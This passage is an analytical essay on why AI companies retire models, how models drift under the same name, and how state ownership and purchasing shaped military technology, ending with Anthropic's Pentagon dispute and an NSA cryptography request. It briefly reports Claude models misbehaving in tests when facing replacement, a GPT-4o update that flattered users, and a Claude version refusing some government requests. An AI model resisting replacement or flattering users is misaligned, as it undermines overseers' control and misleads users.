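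Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August with an introductory price due to last until the end of December, but withdrew the model on 8 October. Google now often sends requests for an old model to its successor, which keeps customers' software running but gives them answers from a model they may never have tested. In September Google wrote that it would keep serving the Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice". Six weeks later it gave notice that it would withdraw two of them, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

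### GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculated that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other model except the original. When GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, OpenAI immediately removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. Nairametrics (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, assured them they would get ample notice of any future retirement. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave them 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again.

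Wu collected 61,846 posts on X from the campaign to keep the model. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten per account. Among the posts that gave a reason, 37 percent mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 31 percent the model's style and the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equal replacement. A post could give two reasons. These figures describe the campaigners, not users in general.

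Some of the losses were practical. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the same campaign, users described the time they had spent learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it. One called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business".

OpenAI (2026) said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. By January it had given newer models more warmth and more adjustable styles, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates demand, because most users didn't pay and so couldn't choose the model. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of paying users.

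The announcement didn't mention safety, although OpenAI had withdrawn an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o flatter users. Wu notes that OpenAI had earlier presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. VentureBeat reported one critic's view that the campaign itself was evidence of the danger, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought to keep it. If the critic is right, users' demand for a model is a poor measure of its value to them. But the argument applies much better to people who depended on GPT-4o for comfort than to people who had built businesses on it.

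After retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI kept two 2024 versions in the API. This makes it less likely that safety was the main reason for the retirement, though people are also less likely to grow attached to a model they use through the API. Campaigners who turned to the API could use the version they knew for only four more days before OpenAI removed it there too. By Wu's account, OpenAI never issued a permanent copy of that version.

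### Why a company that rents out its models withdraws them

AI companies have little to gain from planned obsolescence because they mostly rent out their models. When OpenAI retires a model, ChatGPT subscribers get its replacement for their usual fee.

A company could still use retirements to push customers towards more expensive models, but Google's record is only weak evidence of this. When Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash, it redirected requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which it had launched at a lower price. The successor to Gemini 4 Argon costs the same per token (the fragment of text by which companies charge), but Google warned that the newer model can use more tokens on complex tasks, so the same job may cost more.

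The cost of running old models explains more. Anthropic says it retires them to free capacity for new ones. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* adds that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with their number. A model has to stay loaded on expensive chips to answer promptly, even if few people use it.

Suppose an old model needs at least 16 chips at $3 an hour each, so keeping it ready costs at least $420,000 a year. Suppose also that 100,000 subscribers prefer it to its replacement, but only 1 percent would cancel their $20-a-month subscriptions if it disappeared. The company would lose $240,000 a year in fees, so it would save money by retiring the model. But if keeping the model were worth $1 a month to each of the 100,000 subscribers, together they would lose $1.2 million a year. The company would ignore most of that loss because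 most of them would keep paying.

A public provider that counted every user's loss would keep the model in this example, unless it needed the chips for something more valuable. A private company would also keep the model if it could charge those subscribers an extra dollar. Similarly, OpenAI lets some developers buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

Amazon, which rents out other companies' models, planned to offer Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own API, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026). This suggests that Anthropic had a choice, since the model still worked and another company was willing to run it, though Amazon may simply have promised its customers longer notice. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* doubted the cost argument because OpenAI offered around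 100 models in its API. That is weaker evidence, because a company with more customers can afford to run more models, and many of OpenAI's are small or specialised.

Rapid improvement makes it easier to retire an old model, because most customers move to the new one anyway. But a new model can be better on average and worse at a particular job. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, one developer wrote that only a Gemini 2.5 model did a certain task reliably, and that a newer one invented answers 90 percent of the time. This is one person's account, but it shows why a business can't rely on average benchmark scores to decide whether to switch.

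Safety can be a reason to withdraw a model or to keep it. An old model may lack newer protections. But Anthropic found, in tests using fictional scenarios, that some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement, and it lists this as a risk of retiring models. It also lists possible harm to the models themselves, which it calls its most speculative concern.

Customers who have adapted their software to one company's models find it expensive to leave, so that company can retire a model without losing many of them. But a retirement also forces customers to test a replacement, and they may test a rival's model too. Bulow's theory predicts that competition will make products last longer. But the lifetimes of Anthropic's models seem to have fallen while competition was fierce, perhaps because AI companies compete mainly on having the newest model and need their chips for it.

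Businesses that pay to fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) have the most to lose when it is withdrawn. OpenAI switches off the fine-tuned version together with the original. The customer has made a long-term investment in a model it only rents, and OpenAI can choose the shutdown date without considering that investment.

Retiring a model is different from building a product to fail. The members of the Phoebus cartel spent money to shorten the life of light bulbs, whereas an AI company that retires a model saves the cost of running it. A company can still retire a model too early for its customers, as in the chip example, without planning to make them buy again.

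### Preserving retired models

Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Storing a model costs much less than running it, and keeping the weights allows a retirement to be reversed. But the commitment doesn't give customers access to the weights, and it ends if the company closes, when customers might need them most.

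Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, after 22 months, but made an exception by keeping it available to paying users of its chatbot, and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes it as a model that many users and researchers loved, but doesn't commit the company to keeping other models available in the same way. The exception shows that a company can keep a retired model available if it wants to, but not that Anthropic could afford to do so for every model.

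### Devices that stopped working

When a device depends on an online AI service, its maker can switch that service off after customers have paid for the device. Humane began selling its AI Pin, a small assistant worn on clothing, in April 2024 for $699 plus $24 a month. On 18 February 2025 it announced that the computer maker HP was buying most of its technology for $116 million, and that the pins would lose their connection ten days later. After that, they could no longer answer questions or make calls. Humane offered refunds only to customers within the 90-day return period, so someone who had bought a pin at launch lost the use of these functions after less than 11 months and got no refund.

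Moxie was a $799 robot that talked with children to help them practise social skills. Its maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing because an investor had pulled out of a funding round. It warned that the robots might stop working within days and that it could not refund most customers. Embodied later released OpenMoxie, software that let owners run the robot from their own computers. This kept some of the robots working, but owners had to install it and pay another company for the language model behind the conversations.

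Both companies switched off their devices because they had failed financially and were leaving the business, so neither gained repeat customers by doing it. Warranties and the threat of a bad reputation do little to prevent such shutdowns, because a company that is about to close has no future sales to protect. Requiring companies to publish their server software, or to set aside money for refunds, would protect buyers better. It would also raise the price of new devices and might keep some small firms out of the market, the same drawback that Shavell saw in minimum asset requirements.

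### When a model changes under the same name

A model can remain available but stop working as its users need. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In "version drift", the company keeps the same model but changes its delivery, for example by adjusting safety filters or default settings. In "product drift", the name now refers to a different model, as when Google redirects requests. Companies usually reserve the right to do both in their terms of use.

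Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek put out ten documented releases in 19 months under the single name deepseek-chat. This benefited customers who wanted the latest model, but not those who needed the same answers each month. Since September 2025, OpenAI has also sometimes changed models within a single ChatGPT conversation, switching sensitive exchanges to a different model from the one the user picked.

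*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how model updates can disrupt business software. An updated model may be less accurate, refuse requests it used to accept, or return data in a form that other programs can't read. For example, an accounting program that accepts only a date and an amount could fail if the model starts adding a friendly sentence. The paper recommends automatic tests that block an update until it passes. That works only if the AI company keeps the old version running in the meantime.

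Abraham and Bucknall scored nine AI companies on what they disclose. Eight published release notes, but these covered launches and prices far better than changes in the models' behaviour, and only two companies flagged changes that affected safety. No company gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in its published safety tests. Six had contract terms that restricted or could discourage benchmarking. One person assigned the scores, but a co-author checked the evidence behind each one.

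Outsiders can cheaply detect some changes to models offered through an API. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible next tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the researchers looked for shifts too large to be chance. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. It costs about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for hourly tests using a set of algebra questions.

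Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 probable changes. They couldn't tell whether a change came from the model, the software or the chips, or whether it made the answers worse. The method also works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, and only 23 percent of the services they could reach on a large online marketplace did. The number of changes across the industry is therefore unknown.

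Without such records, customers can only guess what happened. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Became Dramatically Worse After the Release of Gemini*, the developer rossanodr accused Google of degrading an older model to push people towards a more expensive one. That would be planned obsolescence in the strict sense, and Google could have a motive for it even though it rents out its models, if the newer one earned it more. But the developer had no measurements from before and after the alleged change, and couldn't publish the full requests because they contained confidential legal material. Even proof that the model had changed would not establish why, as with Apple's slowed iPhones.

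When a company withdraws a model, researchers who used it may no longer be able to repeat their work. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts about GPT-4o, and OpenAI plans to switch off GPT-4o mini in January 2027. After that, nobody can rerun the analysis with the same model unless OpenAI grants special access. Studies that compare models from different years have the same problem, which Anthropic acknowledges as a drawback of retiring models.

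### Models that users can keep

The maker of an open-weight model can't withdraw it from people who have already downloaded it. A hospital that runs such a model on its own computers can keep the same version for a decade, even if the maker goes bankrupt, and can test any change before adopting it.

The hospital then has to pay for the chips, fix faults and keep the surrounding software secure. It takes on the cost of keeping an idle model available, which the AI company wanted to avoid, and cannot spread that cost across thousands of customers. Researchers are better placed, since they can store the weights cheaply and rent chips only for the days when they repeat an experiment.

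Many users instead pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model for them, and so give up much of the stability. Of the 37 probable changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected, 34 affected open-weight models on such services. This doesn't prove that hosts change models more often than OpenAI or Google do, because the method needs probabilities that aren't available for many closed models.

A host can store a model's numbers less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run but can alter its answers. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used for each model. Another host, Replicate, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so customers can check later that nothing has changed. Both practices are already in commercial use, so the other hosts can't easily argue that they are technically impossible.

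## Military technology: what changes when the state pays or owns

A hospital that wants an AI model to stay the same for ten years has to choose from what developers offer. Armed forces can demand more, because they pay for much of the research behind their weapons and are often the only lawful customer. Military technology also makes it easier to separate the buyer's effect from the owner's, because a state may pay private companies to develop radar, own its nuclear weapons outright, or own a fighter aircraft while the manufacturer keeps the information needed to repair it.

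### American research in the Second World War

In 1941 the US government set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) to put science to military use. Its projects included radar, penicillin and a fuse that set off a shell close to its target. The office did little research itself and instead spent about $536 million on more than 2,200 contracts, mostly with universities such as MIT and companies such as Western Electric. Under one standard contract, the contractor could keep the patents and the government got a free licence. Under another, the government decided who would own them. Private organisations therefore did most of the work and often owned the results, although the state chose the problems.

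*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) examines how this spending affected later invention. Gross and Sampat collected data on every invention the office had funded and sorted patents by county and technology. A county might have received a lot of money for electronics and none for chemistry, so they could compare how patenting developed in each. Counties that had received wartime money for a technology later patented more in it, and gained high-tech start-ups and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention overall also shifted towards the technologies the office had funded.

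Gross and Sampat think the effects lasted because engineers and companies gather where others already work on the same technology. The Cold War may have contributed too, since the armed forces kept buying electronics long after the office closed. The office also gave much of its money to places that were already strong in research, which makes it harder to know how they would have developed without the money. But ownership does not easily explain the shift in technology, because the companies were private before, during and after the war.

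### Facial recognition in China

Government data can influence private research as much as government money can. In China, police forces hire private companies to identify people in surveillance video, and the companies often get access to the video to train their software. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tested whether this access also helped the companies make products for other customers.

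Beraja and colleagues used an extension of difference-in-differences to compare companies whose police contracts gave access to a lot of data with companies whose contracts gave little. Comparing companies with and without contracts would be misleading, because the police may choose companies that are already growing. The study estimated the amount of data from each police force's capacity to collect surveillance video. Companies with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software. Police forces with many cameras may also be more demanding customers, which could explain part of the difference.

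A company can use the same data and trained software in more than one product. Software trained to recognise faces for the police, for example, can also control entry to an office. Police contracts can therefore make the office product cheaper to develop, even if the state neither orders that product nor owns the company.

The state may want capabilities that the public does not need. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that local unrest led Chinese authorities to buy more facial recognition, which then helped to suppress unrest. According to MIT News, the study covered more than 9,000 episodes of unrest, and companies released about 49 percent more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than before. This simple before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence that the contracts caused the increase. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman's earlier summary of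 their research, *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2020), warned that such innovation may reduce privacy.

### Nuclear weapons under public ownership

The history of American nuclear weapons gives little support to the idea that profit is the main reason owners neglect safety. The state owned these weapons outright, and its armed forces wanted them always to work when the president ordered their use and never to explode otherwise. Locks and safety devices help prevent accidental or unauthorized explosions, but officers feared that they could also keep the weapons from working when ordered.

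Sagan (1993), in *The Limits of Safety*, used declassified records to test two theories about organisations that run dangerous technology. The records better fitted the theory that complicated, tightly linked systems will sooner or later fail in ways nobody foresaw, and that organisations with goals besides safety will hide their mistakes instead of learning from them. The rival theory was that organisations can avoid almost all accidents if their leaders put safety first, build in backups and learn from mistakes.

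Many of Sagan's examples come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. In Montana, the Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles into service during the crisis, using improvised procedures that bypassed some of the normal safeguards.

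The Air Force also kept bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, while carrying two bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Two more bombers crashed, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and scattered plutonium. The Air Force stopped the flights only after the Greenland crash.

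In 1981 the Pentagon published a list of 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons since 1950. None caused a nuclear explosion, but that is weak evidence that the weapons were safe. In 1968 the government had set a standard for new weapons that allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident. If the true chance had been one in a hundred, or 10,000 times higher, there would still have been a 72 percent chance of getting through 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion. Some of the accidents involved weapons that could not have produced one, so the record is even weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

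### Locks and safer designs

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, partly because allied troops could get at them. Other weapons got locks much later. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the Air Force had set the Minuteman launch codes to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied using such a code. The Navy's submarines went without comparable locks for even longer, and in 1994 a Pentagon review recommended that the submarines have coded controls by 1997.

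Safer designs also took years to reach existing weapons. In 1974 Sandia's managers urged the government to modify or withdraw older bombs and missiles whose electrical systems might fail in a fire. Bombers on alert beside the runway carried one of these weapons, a short-range missile, until the defence secretary had it removed in 1990.

The Navy made a similar choice about explosives. A nuclear warhead contains ordinary explosive, and laboratories had developed a type that is very unlikely to go off in a fire or crash. But this type is heavier for the same power, so using it would have reduced the new Trident II missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry. The Navy kept the older explosive in the W88 warhead, and placed the warheads around a rocket stage whose fuel could detonate. In 1990 a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell urged Congress to have the choice reconsidered,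 but the W88 is still in service.

Nobody profited from leaving these weapons less safe. The armed forces valued readiness, range and firepower, and people living near the bases bore much of the risk. Secrecy made this easier, because residents of Goldsboro could not object to a risk the government had hidden from them. Schlosser (2013) reports in *Command and Control* that a Sandia study found at least 1,200 nuclear weapons had been in significant accidents or incidents between 1950 and 1968, far more than the public list suggests. Regulators who could close a private reactor could not close a bomber base, just as they have little power over public utilities that break environmental rules.

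The record shows that public ownership is not enough to produce the cautious public project in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Whether a private owner would have done better is unknown, since no company has ever owned a nuclear arsenal. The government's engineers at Sandia weren't ordinary civil servants, because AT&T ran the lab for the government from 1949 to 1993 without taking a profit. They could therefore press for safer weapons without losing sales, but they couldn't refuse to supply weapons they thought unsafe.

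### Aircraft that last and data that stay with the maker

Armed forces keep some equipment far longer than any AI company keeps a model. The last B-52 bomber left the factory in 1962, and the US Air Force plans to fly B-52s, with new engines, into the 2050s. Minuteman III missiles entered service in 1970 and are still in use. Maintaining this equipment is expensive, but the Air Force has repeatedly replaced engines, electronics and rocket fuel because a new bomber or missile would cost even more and take many years to develop.

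An owner can do this only if it can get the parts and knows how to fit them. American law divides the rights to technical data, such as drawings and repair instructions, mainly according to who paid for the development:

| Who paid for the development | What the government can usually do with the data |
|---|---|
| The government | Use them for any purpose and share them with anyone |
| Both | Use and share them for government work, including with rival suppliers |
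| The company | Use them internally, but not give them to a rival to make the part |

The government normally gets broad rights to basic operating and maintenance instructions, even if the company paid for development. But those rights do not cover detailed manufacturing data, and a right to data is of little use if the contract does not require the company to deliver it.

When the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to build the F-35 fighter in 2001, it expected the company to maintain the aircraft throughout its life, so it didn't buy all the technical data it would need to do the work itself. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said in 2023 that this approach created a "perpetual monopoly" and called it "acquisition malpractice".

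The US Government Accountability Office found in *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) that about 55 percent of the fleet could fly at least one of its missions in March 2023, far below the Pentagon's goals. More than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair. Military mechanics told the auditors that they lacked the technical data to do some repairs, so they had to replace parts or wait for contractors. The office reported in *F-35 Sustainment* (2024) that the expected cost of keeping the fleet running had risen by 44 percent in five years, to $1.58 trillion. Part of the increase came from a decision to keep the aircraft in service until 2088.

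Missing data are only one cause of the problem. The Pentagon was also late in setting up its own repair workshops and had too few spare parts. It sometimes failed to use its power as a customer, too. In December 2025 its inspector general reported that F-35s had been unavailable to fly half the time in the 2024 financial year, yet the Pentagon had paid Lockheed Martin about $1.7 billion for maintenance without any reduction. Availability is easy to measure, so a contract could have tied the payment to it.

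Repair data is cheaper to buy while companies are still competing for the contract. Suppose that each bidder would include it for an extra $100 million. If the government declines, and the winner later charges $10,000 more for each of 1,000 repairs a year, the government will have paid an extra $400 million after 40 years. But the official who saved the $100 million will probably have retired long before then. A public owner can therefore neglect durability to save money in the short term, just as an impatient company can.

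This also qualifies Hart and colleagues' argument that a government can safely buy weapons from private companies because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform. A contract can set an aircraft's speed and range on delivery, but it can't easily cover every repair over the next sixty years. Whoever holds the technical data decides how to handle the repairs the contract doesn't cover.

Congress came close to changing this in 2025. Both chambers included repair rights in their drafts of the annual defence bill, with support from Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Tim Sheehy, a Republican. Industry groups objected that companies would invest less in new technology if they had to hand over the results, and that commercial firms might stop selling to the Pentagon. Lawmakers left the main repair provisions out of the final version, which became law in December 2025. The objection has some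 force when a company developed a part with its own money, but much less when taxpayers paid for the development.

### When an AI company refuses the military

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over work the company wouldn't do, whereas the F-35's maker wanted to keep working for the Pentagon. The fullest public account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

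American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the mass surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

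On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to declare the company a risk to the military supply chain, or else to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

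Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Congress wrote the law at issue in Lin's court mainly to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries.

Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that on 4 March, after the designation, a Pentagon official had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She struck down the designation in her case and blocked the wider bans, but the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

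A month later, however, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that two of the three judges found it reasonable to treat Anthropic as a risk after it refused the two uses, and rejected its claim of retaliation. They were concerned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

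On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, American law is unsettled on how severely the government may punish a company for such a refusal.

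### The price and the reach of a refusal

The $200 million agreement was worth little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue by the third quarter of 2026. Losing it to keep the two restrictions would have done the company little financial harm. But Anthropic told Lin's court that the government's penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than 100 business customers asked the company what the dispute meant for them. A company with less money or fewer other customers might have given in.

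Anthropic's refusal is evidence against the view that private owners always put revenue before safety. Some customers and employees admire a company that keeps its principles, so refusing may have had commercial benefits, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on these to outweigh the penalties. A state laboratory would have had no comparable right to refuse. Its engineers could have objected or resigned, like Sandia's, but the government would have made the final decision.

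That power is worrying if the company's judgement is poor. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Voters also can't remove Anthropic's founders as they can a government that misuses AI. But the developer usually knows best where its model fails. The argument for letting it refuse is therefore stronger for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's objection was mainly about reliability, than for surveillance, where it was largely about what the law should allow.

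Anthropic also had less control over Claude than the dispute suggested. Lin found it undisputed that, after delivering a model, the company could not see how the Pentagon used it, change the model or switch it off, so the two restrictions were only contractual promises. In this respect, the Pentagon depended less on Anthropic after delivery than it does on the maker of the F-35. Training can still limit what a model will do. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help arrange a suitable version.

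Anthropic also could not stop the military from getting AI elsewhere. Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. A company that refuses can keep its own model out of a dangerous use, but it prevents that use only if its rivals also refuse or have nothing good enough to offer.

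The government also has stronger tools than purchasing. In June 2026 it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, though it had wanted fewer limits on a model in the earlier contract dispute. UNB, a news agency, reported that Anthropic took both models offline to comply but argued that the security concerns didn't justify the restrictions.

### The request to pause cryptography research

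Late in 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, reportedly tried to slow private research without a contract or a public order. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the agency asked both companies to halt their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. According to the report, the agency wanted any further research left to a small team working closely with it.

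In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They planned to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. The statement didn't announce a pause. Constantin (2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

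VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Google had made similar but more limited progress, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. Officials feared that China might steal the research. VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, which he compared to "a secret regulatory regime". Two days later, Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the agency disputed the reports of a pause. The companies' discovery and their contact with the government are therefore well established, but the exact request and its effect are not.

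The companies had several reasons to cooperate. They could hardly lawfully sell a method of breaking encryption, and their own businesses depend on secure payments and messages. A government that can restrict exports or cancel contracts may not need to give a formal order. Their cooperation therefore doesn't show how a company would respond if the government asked it to stop work on a profitable product.

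It is also uncertain whether a pause would make the public safer. A pause could reduce the risk that a dangerous method leaks before banks and other organisations have replaced the vulnerable systems. But in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay within a few laboratories or one country. If a foreign laboratory found the same weaknesses, a pause in America would leave defenders with less warning.

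The NSA's two jobs give it mixed motives, since a weakness that endangers American banks may also help it read foreign messages. Its influence has both weakened and strengthened private cryptography before. In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the American standard. According to a declassified history of the agency, the NSA wanted a 48-bit key, IBM preferred 64 bits, and they settled on 56. Trying every possible 56-bit key takes 1/256 of the work needed for 64 bits. But IBM had strengthened the cipher against a powerful form of attack that was not yet publicly known, and kept this quiet at the agency's request. IBM's Don Coppersmith did not explain that part of the design until 1994. Before then, the banks that relied on the cipher could not tell whether secret government advice had made it weaker or stronger.
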